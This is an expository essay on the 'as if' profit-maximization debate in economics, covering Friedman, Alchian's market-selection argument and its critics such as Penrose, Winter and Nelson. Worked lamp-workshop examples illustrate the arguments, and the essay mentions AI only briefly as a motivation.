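# As-if rationality and market selection in economics, and what they suggest about predicting AI systems

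## Whether firms maximize profit, and the "as if" answer

In economics, an as-if model predicts behaviour by assuming that an agent optimizes, without claiming that the agent reasons that way. The standard example is the firm. Economists predict what firms will charge and produce by assuming that each one maximizes profit, although few managers do the calculations this would take. From the late 1930s to the mid-1950s, economists in Britain and the United States argued over whether that mattered. One answer was that, under competition, firms that stray too far from what is profitable lose money and go out of business, so the remaining firms look like maximizers whatever their managers had in mind. Economists later applied the same reasoning to traders in financial markets.

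### The textbook firm

In the model of the firm, marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and marginal revenue is what selling one more unit adds to total revenue. Another unit raises profit if marginal revenue is above marginal cost and lowers it if marginal revenue is below, so a firm that wants to maximize profit expands until the two are equal.

Suppose a workshop that makes lamps pays $10 a day in rent and $4 in labour and materials for each lamp, and loses one sale a day for every dollar it adds to the price. It can sell seven lamps a day at $13, eight at $12 or nine at $11, which bring in $91, $96 and $99. The eighth lamp adds $5 to revenue and $4 to cost, so it is worth making, but the ninth adds only $3 to revenue and still costs $4. The workshop does best with eight lamps, for a profit of $54; with seven or nine it would make $53. The rent doesn't affect the choice,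 because it is the same however many lamps the workshop makes.

In a market with many sellers of an identical product, no single firm can change the price, so each firm's marginal revenue equals the market price. Each firm produces until its marginal cost rises to that price.

### What businessmen told the economists

To find its best price, the workshop has to know how many lamps it would sell at prices it has never charged. In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch reported that businessmen did not set prices this way. Their evidence, as Mongin (1997) describes it in *The Marginalist Controversy*, was questionnaire answers from an unrepresentative sample of 38 firms, a high proportion of which set prices by "full cost". Such a firm estimates its average cost at some normal level of output and adds a percentage margin. If the lamp workshop regards ten lamps a day as normal,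 its average cost is $5. Doubling that gives a price of $10, at which it sells ten lamps for a profit of $50. It would have needed a margin of 140 per cent to reach $12. Hall and Hitch concluded that a rule of thumb like this could produce the maximum profit only by accident, but they defended the firms that used it, arguing that producers cannot know their demand curves.

Around 1940 a minimum wage raised labour costs in the southern United States relative to the North, but in some of the affected industries employment grew more in the South. The American economist Richard Lester asked companies how they reacted when their relative costs went up. Their most frequent answer was to make production more efficient. Next came labour-saving devices, greater sales effort, and changes in price or quality. Cutting output and employment, which the competitive model predicts, came last. The most frequent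 answer was also a problem for the theory, because a firm that can find savings when it needs them had been passing up profit before.

Fritz Machlup answered Lester, Hall and Hitch in the *American Economic Review* in 1946 and 1947. Machlup distrusted questionnaires because their samples can be skewed and their answers ambiguous. He added that the replies counted only against the simplest model, short-run profit maximization under perfect competition, and that other profit-maximizing models could accommodate them. For example, a cartel might use full-cost pricing to keep its members' prices aligned. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* also attributes to Machlup the argument that a firm might have adopted its routine when it was the most profitable procedure and not updated it since.

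Most American economists considered the matter closed after a conference in 1953, at which R. B. Heflebower reported that margins over cost moved roughly with demand over the business cycle. Mongin finds this a weak ending. The British economist Joan Robinson had already derived an exact formula for the margin of a profit-maximizing monopolist:

(P − MC) / P = 1/e

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost and e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. For the lamp workshop at $12, both sides equal two thirds. Heflebower did not test the formula, even roughly, and was satisfied that margins responded to demand at all. Economists kept the model without having checked its most precise prediction.

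### Friedman's reply

In the defence that economists remember best, the surveys are irrelevant. The Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1966) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. The predictions can concern past events that nobody has yet looked up, as well as future ones. But they must concern the phenomena that the theorist set out to explain, which in this case are prices and quantities, not managers' thoughts. Friedman wrote that asking businessmen how they decide is about as useful for testing the theory as asking octogenarians to account for their long lives.

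Friedman illustrates this with the physics of falling bodies. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance s that a body falls in a vacuum in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. So the useful question is where the formula is accurate enough, not whether the assumption of a vacuum is true. Friedman counts the answer as part of the hypothesis.

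The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, objects that the comparison mismatches the assumptions. Assuming a vacuum removes a minor influence, air resistance, to isolate a real cause, gravity, whereas assuming that firms maximize profit identifies the cause itself. The proper counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that firms have no motives besides profit. An economist can accept that this may not be strictly true and still care a good deal whether firms pursue profit at all.

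Friedman also conceded in a footnote that part of Lester's paper met the proper standard. Lester had cited figures on how employment responded to changes in minimum wages, which bear directly on the theory's predictions. Of the other papers in the exchange, only a brief comment by George Stigler discussed these figures.

Generations of students learned the essay's argument through two further examples. In one, Friedman supposes that every leaf on a tree looks for the sunniest spot its neighbours have left free, knows enough physics to find it, and can jump there instantly. This assumption correctly predicts that foliage is generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where a hill or another obstacle shades that side. A description in terms of choice can therefore summarize quite accurately a process that involves no choice. But the example does not show that we can ignore the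 process. Friedman gives the real explanation, which is that sunlight makes leaves grow, and prefers it because it belongs to a more general theory. The two accounts also make different predictions in new conditions. If somebody builds a wall on the south side of the tree, leaves that could jump would rearrange themselves the same afternoon. Someone who knows about growth would instead expect the change to take seasons.

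The other example is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations for the best path of each ball and then strikes accordingly. Real players do not do this, and one might say that he "just figures it out." Friedman trusts the prediction because a person who could not somehow reach nearly the same result would not be an expert. The example shows that practice can bring people close to an optimum without calculation. But managers may not resemble expert players, because their feedback is much worse. A player sees at once whether the ball drops, while a manager sees only the profit the firm made at the price it charged, not the profit it would have made at another price.

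Friedman's defence assumes that economists have confirmed the market-level claim that prices and quantities settle where firms' profits are greatest, so errors about what managers can calculate do no harm. In a 1963 comment, reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007), Herbert Simon replied that nobody has observed whether real firms are at their profit-maximizing positions, and that an investigator would be no more able than the firm to work out where that position is.

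### Three claims in one phrase

Part of the trouble is that "as if" claims vary widely in strength. In the weakest kind, the model is just a convenient summary. The sentence about leaves seeking sunlight replaces a long list of rules about trees in open fields, on northern slopes and in forests, and Friedman says that its advantage over the list is economy. A summary like this is good if it is compact and fits the known cases, but that alone gives no assurance that it will hold in a different kind of case.

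A much bolder claim is that the model predicts each individual. The billiard example is a claim about an individual, and so is Friedman's statement that individual firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products. A single firm can count against this kind of claim. If the lamp workshop keeps charging $10 when $12 would earn more, the model is wrong about that workshop.

Machlup defended only a claim about the aggregate. *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967) returned to an analogy from the original exchange two decades earlier. A theory of how drivers overtake would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, while an actual driver sizes up the situation and goes. If fog comes down on a wet road, the theory predicts that traffic will slow and accidents will increase. It does not predict that any particular driver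 will slow down, and the prediction may fail if there are only a few cars on the road. Machlup held that, in the same way, an economist can use price theory to predict how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what that price will be or what a particular company will charge. The theory offers only a presumption about how that company will respond to the wage rise. The firm in the theory is a "mental construct" that links a change in conditions to a change in prices.

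On this reading, Hall and Hitch's 38 firms do little damage to the theory, since individual firms can behave in many different ways while the industry moves as predicted. But the theory then predicts less. Machlup accepts that its predictions are qualitative, with little guide to the size of the effect, and that industries with few firms need a richer model. D. Wade Hands, in an essay that Hausman also reprints, observes that a prediction of direction alone is far easier to get right than one of direction and size, so its success is weaker evidence. The aggregate reading also needs a reason why individual firms' deviations do not add up. They might cancel out, or competition might drive out the firms that deviate most.

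The aggregate outcome economists usually have in mind is competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. Suppose three buyers each want one lamp and value it at $10, $8 and $5, while three sellers can each supply one lamp at a cost of $3, $6 and $9. At any price between $6 and $8, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so the equilibrium quantity is two lamps. The gains from trade, which are the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs, total $9, the most possible in this market. Allocative efficiency is the share of the largest possible gains that traders actually realize. If the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, and the $8 buyer with the $3 seller, the gains are only $6 and allocative efficiency is two thirds. Competitive equilibrium and allocative efficiency both concern who trades and at what price, and an economist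 can compute them without knowing how anyone decided.

### Knowing when the model will fail

The main objection to Friedman's method is that a theory's past success may not show whether it will work in new circumstances. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, accepts for the sake of argument that people only want a theory to predict some limited class of phenomena correctly, but he denies that such predictions are the only evidence worth having. Someone buying a used car only wants it to run well, but a sensible buyer still looks under the hood, because a road test samples only a little of the car's future performance. A mechanic's opinion is most useful when the owner plans to use the car in a new way, or when it breaks down. Likewise, an economist who knows only that the profit-maximizing model has worked so far cannot tell whether it will work in an industry with three firms, or after a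 sudden change in technology. Hausman grants that inspection is less pressing when a theory has a long record of success, but economists usually want a theory for cases where they do not yet have that record.

The physicist with the falling ball has a more general theory that accounts for much of the error air resistance causes and indicates when to stop trusting the simple formula. Selection could play that part for the model of the firm. Selection is the process by which competition shrinks or removes firms that do badly and lets those that do well expand. According to the selection argument, which Friedman invoked briefly in support of the model, the surviving firms therefore behave as an optimizing model says. If the argument is correct, it explains why the model works and gives reason to doubt it in industries where firms that do badly survive anyway, or where conditions have changed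 since the present firms were selected. As Mäki recalls, Tjalling Koopmans insisted in 1957 that economists who rely on selection must also develop a theory of how it works. The same question of why a model works and where to doubt it arises for AI systems, whose inner workings researchers also understand poorly.

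## How market selection could make survivors look like maximizers

The idea that competition might replace calculation was in print as early as 1939. That year, the Oxford economist Roy Harrod compared new business procedures to mutations in a paper quoted by HET Website. He wrote that a procedure may have begun by accident, but if it displaced others because it gave better results, it is no accident that firms still use it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, published in 1950, three years before Friedman's essay, Armen Alchian worked out how such a process could run and what an economist could predict from it.

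### Why "maximize profit" is not an instruction

The lamp workshop knew how many lamps it would sell at each price. A real firm cannot foresee its sales and costs like this, and it often cannot solve a problem with many variables even when a best answer exists. Alchian took up the economist Gerhard Tintner's argument that, as a result, each action open to the firm has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and the spreads of different actions overlap.

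Suppose the workshop can make a plain lamp that will earn between $40 and $60 a day, or a fashionable one that could bring anything from a loss of $50 to a profit of $200. If all outcomes in each range are equally likely, the fashionable lamp earns more on average, $75 against $50, but it may well turn out worse. Alchian says it is nonsensical to ask which is the maximum. Someone with enough information could say afterwards which lamp would have earned more, but nobody can choose between them beforehand just by aiming to maximize profit.

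The workshop could choose the option with the higher average. Alchian objects that this ignores the spread of outcomes, and so leaves out the uncertainty that caused the problem. Friedman later did something similar by writing of "expected returns" instead of profits. That gives the firm a definite goal, but the firm still needs to know the odds.

Alchian had met this difficulty in his own work. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the 1950 paper to his time at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that grew out of a US Air Force project. Charles Hitch, of the Oxford full-cost survey, directed its economics division. Alchian examined the labour costs of 22 types of military aircraft from the Second World War. Engineers predicted these costs with "learning curves", on which the labour needed for each further aircraft falls by a fixed percentage, typically 20, every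 time total output doubles. For a run of 1,000 aircraft, the predictions were wrong by 25 per cent on average. Planners therefore could not reliably choose between two programmes unless the predicted costs differed by more than the likely error.

RAND's economists also disagreed about what to optimize. In January 1950, RAND presented the Air Force with a study that compared designs for bombing systems by cost, weight of aircraft lost and number of aircrews lost, each relative to the damage inflicted. The analysts relied mainly on cost, largely because it was the easiest to calculate. Air Force critics, nearly all of them former aircrew, were furious, and better methods of calculation would not have settled the argument.

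### Survival without foresight

Alchian answered by looking at results instead of intentions. Firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that lose money disappear, whether reasoning or luck was responsible. Positive profit is a much weaker requirement than maximum profit. The workshop that charges $10 for its lamps survives under this rule, even though it earns $50 a day when it could earn $54.

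A better rival can drive out a profitable firm. Suppose some workshops can make a lamp for $6, counting all their costs, and others for $7. At a price of $8, both kinds make money. If the $6 workshops then expand and push the price down to $6.50, the others start to lose money and eventually close. But a $5 method that nobody has tried doesn't threaten the $6 workshops. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

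Alchian temporarily assumes that firms have no foresight or motive, to show how much selection can do without their help. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be there. An observer who saw only these drivers might call them wise or efficient, although they were merely lucky. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

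Alchian describes such survivors as adopted by their environment, though an onlooker would say they had adapted to it. He gives the same account of plants on the sunny side of a building that Friedman later gave of leaves. The economist in the Chicago story relies on knowing where the petrol is and on the travellers varying enough that some went that way, since otherwise all the traffic would have stopped.

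### How long luck can last

A firm could survive for generations by luck, so its survival does not prove skill. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. Alchian reports that after ten years a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing, and that if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

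The reason is that the number of pairs falls quickly at first and then very slowly. For a fair coin, the share of pairs still playing after N tosses is approximately

√(2 / πN)

This formula gives about 80 pairs still playing after ten years and eight after a thousand, slightly lower than Alchian's figures. It also implies that more than 99 per cent of pairs finish on the first day, but that about 71 per cent of those still playing after ten years last another ten. Old pairs are therefore much less likely to stop soon than new ones, although they all toss the same kind of coin. Someone who found this pattern among firms might well attribute it to experience.

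Alchian concludes that we cannot infer skill from the age of a business without knowing how many businesses started, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He adds that one might even argue there are too few old firms for luck to be the explanation.

In some conditions, luck can work against the best firms. The introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of its skill and a random term. If luck tends to persist from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common, outstanding results come increasingly from luck, and selection disfavours the most skilled firms. This result depends on the kind of luck the model assumes, but it means that a long period of selection doesn't guarantee that the surviving firms are skilled.

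### A wage rise to which no firm responds

Alchian applies this reasoning to the dispute between Lester and Machlup. In his example, real wages rise, and every businessman tells the investigator that he does not adjust his workforce. Alchian argues that the industry can still come to use less labour relative to capital.

Suppose that ten workshops use four hours of labour and $2 worth of machinery for each lamp, while ten others use two hours of labour and $4 worth of machinery. At a wage of $1 an hour, a lamp costs $6 either way. If all 20 workshops make the same number of lamps, the industry uses one hour of labour for every dollar of machinery. If the wage then rises to $1.50, a lamp costs the first group $8 and the second group $7. If the price settles at $7.50, the workshops that use more labour lose 50 cents on every lamp. Once half of them have closed, the industry uses 0.8 hours of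 labour per dollar of machinery. What the owners told the investigator was true, and the standard prediction about the industry was also correct.

Alchian concluded that asking firms how they make decisions cannot test the theory. His argument rules out the answers Lester received as evidence against it, but not Lester's employment figures.

The prediction is that the average characteristics of the surviving firms, or of new ones that replace them, will move in a certain direction, even if no individual firm changes its ways. This provides the support that Machlup's claim about aggregates lacked, but the response will be slow, since the industry changes only as fast as firms close, grow or enter.

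Levallois argues that this reasoning is primarily statistical and only secondarily biological. Alchian had learned statistics from W. Allen Wallis, who taught the methods of R. A. Fisher, a founder of both modern statistics and the mathematical theory of natural selection. The underlying model is the physics of gases. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but temperature and pressure are predictable because they average over an enormous number of molecules. Alchian makes the comparison himself in a footnote, remarking that atoms and electrons do not know the laws of nature. An early draft contained no biology, and he added the biological analogy because readers thought it would help. Levallois notes in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that the economist Edith Penrose, who objected in 1952 that the analogy left out conscious motives, also called it "very modern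 in its emphasis on uncertainty and statistical probabilities".

Averaging explains only part of the wage example. It can make an industry steadier than the firms in it, but the labour-capital ratio falls because some firms close and others do not. Here Alchian's argument is closer to Fisher's account of evolution, in which selection uses up the differences in fitness that drive it. Selection among firms would stop once the remaining firms were equally profitable, even if they all still used the $6 method.

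### Copying and searching

Alchian first showed what selection could do without foresight. He did not believe that businessmen act at random, so he then added some foresight, in the form of imitation and trial and error.

Firms that cannot work out the best action can still see which firms are doing well and copy what they have in common. Alchian explains many business conventions this way, including customary markups, standard accounting ratios and the habit of following another firm's price changes. On this view, firms follow the full-cost rule that Hall and Hitch reported because it once seemed to work for somebody. Imitation also protects managers, because a decision that departs from custom looks innovative if it succeeds but reckless and inexcusable if it fails.

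In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. A firm that tries to copy a rival and gets it slightly wrong may innovate by accident, and if the new feature is profitable, other firms try to copy it. Profitable behaviour can therefore spread without any firm closing. But firms can only copy what they see, so if a successful firm was merely lucky, like one of Borel's surviving pairs, its imitators will spread a habit that had nothing to do with its success. Several economists, including Penrose and Sidney Winter, thought Alchian had not explained what keeps a firm's behaviour stable enough for selection to act on it.

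Trial and error looks more promising, since a firm could reach maximum profit by keeping changes that raise profit and reversing those that lower it. Alchian says this requires at least two conditions. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which means comparing the result with what its other options would have brought. Profit must also rise at every step on the way to the maximum.

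The lamp workshop shows how easily the comparison can mislead a firm. The workshop has been earning $50 a day at a price of $10, and it tries $11, which would normally raise its profit to $53. But that month demand falls by two lamps a day at any price, and its profit drops to $39. The owner decides that the higher price was a mistake and reverses it, although the workshop would have earned only $38 at $10. Alchian writes that in a changing environment "trial and error becomes survival or death," because a firm learns little more than whether its results are tolerable.

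To illustrate the other condition, Alchian imagines a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can reach the top of its rock by always crawling upwards, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because that might require climbing down first or hopping to another rock. Similarly, a workshop that makes small improvements to its handcraft may never discover that a factory would be cheaper, if a half-finished factory is worse than either. Alchian thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against both conditions holding in economic life.

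An industry can do better than a single firm because its firms start with different practices. Some will arrive at more profitable practices than others, and selection can favour those firms. Alchian calls this a "shotgun process", in which the economic system, not the individual, discovers success. However, selection can only favour practices that some firm has already tried.

Alchian concluded that how common a type of behaviour becomes depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Suppose one firm in a thousand tries an excellent method and nine in ten of those firms survive, while half of all firms try a mediocre method and three in ten of those survive. The survivors using the mediocre method then outnumber those using the excellent one by more than 160 to one. The excellent method could overtake the mediocre one if selection continued for long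 enough, but until then an economist who predicted the most viable behaviour would be badly wrong. Alchian warned that economists may be assuming too much if they expect firms to converge, by adaptation or by selection, on what perfect foresight would have chosen. He added that predictions about a tax or a minimum wage are only as trustworthy as the assumption that firms were near the optimum beforehand.

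### From relative success to maximum profit

Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke went further in 1951, arguing that if firms compete actively, only those that come close to the optimum, by luck or skill, will earn enough to survive in the long run. Economists can then make predictions about the aggregate "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

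This works by raising the standard for survival. A workshop with costs of $7 survives when the price is $8. As cheaper producers expand, the price falls towards the cost of the best method in use, and once it gets there, any firm with higher costs makes a loss. There is then no difference between making a profit and making the largest possible profit. Enke did not extend this argument to isolated monopolies, where no rival pushes the price down. Alchian had already rejected the argument that perfect competition makes the two aims equivalent, because it relied on "a very implausible assumption" that obscured an important difference. Blume and Easley point out that selection cannot favour profit maximizers if an industry has none.

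Friedman's 1953 version is bolder and has fewer conditions. He argues that a firm prospers and acquires resources to expand when its behaviour is consistent with maximizing returns, whatever determines that behaviour, even habit or chance. Other firms tend to lose resources and need outside money to keep going. Natural selection therefore "helps to validate the hypothesis" that firms maximize returns. Friedman adds that, given natural selection, economists can accept the hypothesis largely because they judge that it summarizes the conditions for survival.

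Enke had limited the conclusion to aggregates in actively competitive industries. Friedman used selection to support a hypothesis about individual firms, and in this passage he does not say how intense competition must be. Without strong competition, a firm can fail to maximize without losing resources. The $10 lamp workshop earns less than it could every day and still has $50 to reinvest. Friedman gave selection less weight than the long record of economists using the hypothesis without finding its predictions contradicted, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document.

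Economists often credit Alchian with the stronger claim. David Henderson, in a biography on Econlib, attributes to him the view that the surviving companies came close to maximizing profits, and Levallois also reads the 1950 paper as describing an industry that ends up with only maximizing firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, argues that Alchian clearly rejected this view, and blames the confusion on economists who took Friedman's account of the paper at face value. Kay is right about the main claim, given the race in which everyone loafs and the warning about convergence. But the misreading is understandable, because Alchian also wrote that survival conditions "may push" firms' characteristics towards an optimum that none of them can know, and a reader can easily take this to mean that firms reach it.

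### The argument in premises

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley split the general argument into two claims. The first is that market forces weed out firms that do not maximize profit, and the second is that standard equilibrium theory describes the resulting market. They also distinguish two ways poor results could remove a firm. It may run out of earnings to reinvest, or investors may refuse to fund it.

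For selection to justify the maximizing model in full, the following would all have to be true, at least approximately:

1. Firms behave differently from one another, and at least one of them behaves as a profit maximizer would.
2. A firm's behaviour persists, or other firms copy it accurately, for long enough that its profits can affect how common it becomes.
3. Over that time, realized profits depend more on behaviour than on luck.
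4. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink or close, without outside money to keep them going.
5. Competition is strong enough that a firm well short of the maximum makes a loss, or grows so much more slowly than its rivals that it ceases to matter.
6. The most profitable behaviour remains the same until selection has done its work, even as the firms that practise it grow.
7. Once the remaining firms are maximizers or close to it, prices and quantities settle where the standard model puts them.

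Alchian's own claim rests on much weaker assumptions. An economist can predict that a wage rise will lower an industry's labour-capital ratio if firms differ in how much labour they use, these differences last, and higher costs make a firm more likely to shrink or close. The economist does not have to assume that any firm maximizes profit, or that competition will eliminate every firm that falls short. Simon's objection about locating the maximum also has less force here, because the economist can tell that higher wages do the most harm to firms that use the most labour without knowing where the maximum is.

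## What selection needs, and how strong it is among real firms

Critics began to question these premises almost at once. Edith Penrose, later known for a theory of how firms grow, published an article on biological analogies in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. As Levallois recounts, Penrose accepted analogies that only make a dull analysis livelier, but thought that using an analogy to explain something required some reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. She could not find such a reason for natural selection and the firm.

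### Inheritance and the source of competition

One thing missing was inheritance. Animals pass on traits through their genes, so a trait that helps them survive becomes more common in later generations. Firms have no equivalent. If a lamp workshop does well by charging $12, that price becomes more common only if the workshop keeps charging it as it grows or other workshops copy it. Alchian had offered imitation as the counterpart of heredity, but an owner can abandon a pricing method overnight, which an animal cannot do with its genes.

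Penrose also asked where competition comes from. In nature it follows from reproduction, because organisms produce more young than their surroundings can feed. Nothing similar forces people to start or expand firms. If entrepreneurs create competition by seeking profit, then an argument that starts from competition already assumes the profit motive it was supposed to do without. According to the HET Website, Alchian replied in 1953 that Penrose had confused intended profits with realized profits, and that selection depends only on realized profits.

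This answers half of the objection. A workshop that keeps losing money will close, whatever its owner wants. But the workshops that made lamps for $7 got into trouble only because the $6 workshops expanded until the price fell to $6.50. If the owners of the $6 workshops had been content with a comfortable income, everyone could have stayed in business. So the argument needs some people who want to grow or earn more, though they don't have to be good at calculating how.

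Penrose also thought that treating innovations as chance mutations, with no room for human purposes, left them unexplained. She thought biological language had a political effect too, making the growth of big business seem inevitable and drawing attention away from public policy. Later in life she became more favourable to such analogies, and praised the evolutionary economics of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, which left more room for deliberate choice.

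### Winter's questions

Winter started a Yale dissertation on the selection argument in 1959. At the time, most economists knew the argument only as a "crutch" for standard theory, as Winter (1987) put it in *Competition and Selection*, and few had looked at what it required. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined Friedman's version with simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's work as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximizers.

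In a simple industry where prices stay fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, profit maximizers grow fastest and eventually account for nearly all production. Winter asked what else has to be true for selection to favor them.

For selection to work, some firm must first try the near-optimal behaviour, which may not happen even when the methods are well known elsewhere. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to a randomly chosen group of large textile plants near Mumbai. The consultants introduced practices that had been standard in other countries for decades, such as recording defects and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The owners had not adopted these practices earlier because they had not heard of some of them and doubted that others would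 be profitable. Most of their rivals were no better informed, so this had not put them at a competitive disadvantage.

The behaviour also has to last. Friedman had said that a firm's behaviour could come from habit or chance, but these have different consequences for selection. Suppose a workshop picks a new price at random every month. One month it charges $12, earns more and can afford to expand, but the next month the larger workshop charges something else. Selection has enlarged the workshop without making any behaviour more common. If the workshop charged $12 out of habit, its growth would make that price more common.

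Profits also have to turn into growth, but an owner may spend them on other things or not want to manage a second workshop. And if people keep opening workshops that charge $10, the industry will still contain some, even if competition closes each one within a few years.

Lastly, conditions have to stay the same for long enough. They can change for outside reasons, such as a new tax, or because of selection itself. Blume and Easley point out that prices shift as some firms grow and others shrink, so the behaviour that was most profitable at the start may not remain the most profitable.

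### Routines as the firm's memory

Nelson and Winter's 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* proposed that firms' routines persist. Routines are settled ways of doing things such as setting prices, ordering materials and hiring, and they largely determine what a firm does at any given time. Firms also search for better routines, particularly when results are poor.

This picture owed much to researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who studied how decisions were made inside large companies in the 1950s and early 1960s. They found that companies set prices and output levels and chose combinations of inputs through standard procedures and local problem-solving, not by comparing the alternatives case by case. Winter does not regard this as bad management. Those who feel the profit motive most strongly are usually at the top of a company, far from the people who set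 individual prices, and they may be wise to let everyday operations run on "automatic pilot" while they attend to other things. Winter also distinguishes the procedure written in a manual from the pattern that people actually repeat. Selection can act only on the repeated pattern, since a manual that nobody follows has no effect on profits.

The book's chapter *Skills* explains routines by comparing them to an individual's skills. A skill is a smooth sequence of actions that usually works in the context where it normally occurs. A good typist produces "through" without thinking but has to slow down for "hguorht", the same letters in reverse. Much of a skill is also tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot fully explain it. In an example the chapter takes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, swimmers stay afloat partly by keeping more air than usual in their lungs, yet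 most of them do not know that they do this. Friedman's billiard player was skilled in this sense too. Friedman took the skill as a reason to expect nearly optimal shots, and Nelson and Winter also took it as a reason to ask what would happen on an unfamiliar table.

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan tested the comparison by having pairs of people cooperate in a card game. With practice, the pairs became faster and more reliable because they learned to repeat the same sequences of moves. This habit also sometimes kept them from noticing that a different sequence would have been shorter.

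Firms that follow routines can produce an industry that looks like the textbook one. In one simulation, Nelson and Winter started with 35 firms that did not maximize. A firm kept its production technique as long as its return on capital was above 16 per cent, and otherwise looked for a similar technique or copied another firm. The simulated economy's output per worker, wages and use of capital followed paths broadly like those of the United States between 1909 and 1949, which economists had explained with a model of maximizing firms. That model's success on the same data is therefore not much evidence that firms maximize, though the match does not prove that real firms behaved like the simulated ones. Winter complains that economists still count such successes in favour of the standard theory, although these successes cannot distinguish it from its rivals.

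### Survivors under new conditions

Selection can test only what a firm does in the situations that arise. This was Winter's central objection, and it applies even if selection has worked perfectly so far.

Suppose there are many towns with one lamp workshop each. Every workshop faces the demand and costs of the original example, and lenders have already closed those that earned less than the maximum of $54 a day. Some of the remaining workshops calculate the most profitable price, others charge three times the cost of labour and materials, and the rest have always charged $12. Then the cost of labour and materials rises from $4 a lamp to $6.

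| How the workshop sets its price | Price and daily profit at a cost of $4 | Price and daily profit at a cost of $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the most profitable price | $12, profit $54 | $13, profit $39 |
| Charges three times the cost | $12, profit $54 | $18, profit $14 |
| Always charges $12 | $12, profit $54 | $12, profit $38 |

Before the change, an economist who assumes that workshops maximize profit always predicts every workshop's price correctly, and no amount of data on prices and profits would reveal that the workshops use different methods. After the change, the economist predicts that the price will rise by $1. Workshops that triple their costs raise it by $6 and lose three quarters of their sales, while those that always charge $12 do not raise it. If the three methods are equally common, the average price rises by $2.33, more than twice the predicted amount.

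Nelson and Winter argued that routines are tested thoroughly only under conditions that last a long time, so there is no reason to expect survivors to be well adapted to conditions they have rarely met. Selection therefore supports the model best when conditions stay the same, but economists, as Machlup stressed, mostly want the model to predict the effects of a change.

Further selection might eventually correct the error if lenders close the workshops that charge $18, but that takes time, and a government that has just raised a tax wants to know what will happen next year. There may also be no workshops left that calculate their prices. While the cost was $4, calculating earned no more than the other methods, so the practice could have disappeared by chance.

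The objection is weaker if past conditions varied. If the cost had moved between $3 and $6 for many years, the workshops that triple it would often have earned less than the rest, and lenders would probably have closed them. But the workshops that always charge $12 would have been very hard to remove. If prices are in whole dollars, these workshops earn the maximum at a cost of $3, $4 or $5, and only a dollar a day less than the maximum at $6. A method that loses its user almost no money can survive selection even if it makes the model's prediction wrong.

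Alchian's prediction about wages is less vulnerable, because it does not require any firm to respond well to the new wage.

A laboratory experiment shows the same difficulty in people who have learned by practice. In *The Emergence of Path-Dependent Behaviors in Cooperative Contexts*, Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo (1997) used Cohen and Bacdayan's card game. Some pairs practised on hands that suited one strategy, and others on hands that suited another. All the pairs then played the same hands, and many stuck with the strategy they had practised, even where the other was better. At the end of practice, an observer who had seen only one group's hands would have thought that group well adapted.

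Organizational researchers call the corresponding problem in companies a "competency trap". *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which organizations get into difficulty because they have learned. The capabilities they built under the old conditions are especially unsuited to the new ones.

### Lucas on optimal behaviour as a resting state

The Chicago economist Robert Lucas accepted much of this picture but drew a more favourable conclusion about standard theory. In *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory*, Lucas (1986) viewed a person as a collection of decision rules and preferences for judging their results. People try new rules, keep those that work well and drop the rest. Lucas thought of economics as the study of rules that are "steady states of some adaptive process", meaning rules that have worked in a range of situations, so people no longer revise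 them much as they gain experience.

On this view, an economist can leave out trial and error when predicting how people behave in situations they have met many times. For example, it is reasonable to use an optimizing model to predict a commuter's route after five years in a city, but not on the first morning. Lucas's process happens within a person and does not require bankruptcies, so it can be much faster than selection among firms. But it needs the same things Alchian said trial and error needs, including results that show whether a change was an improvement.

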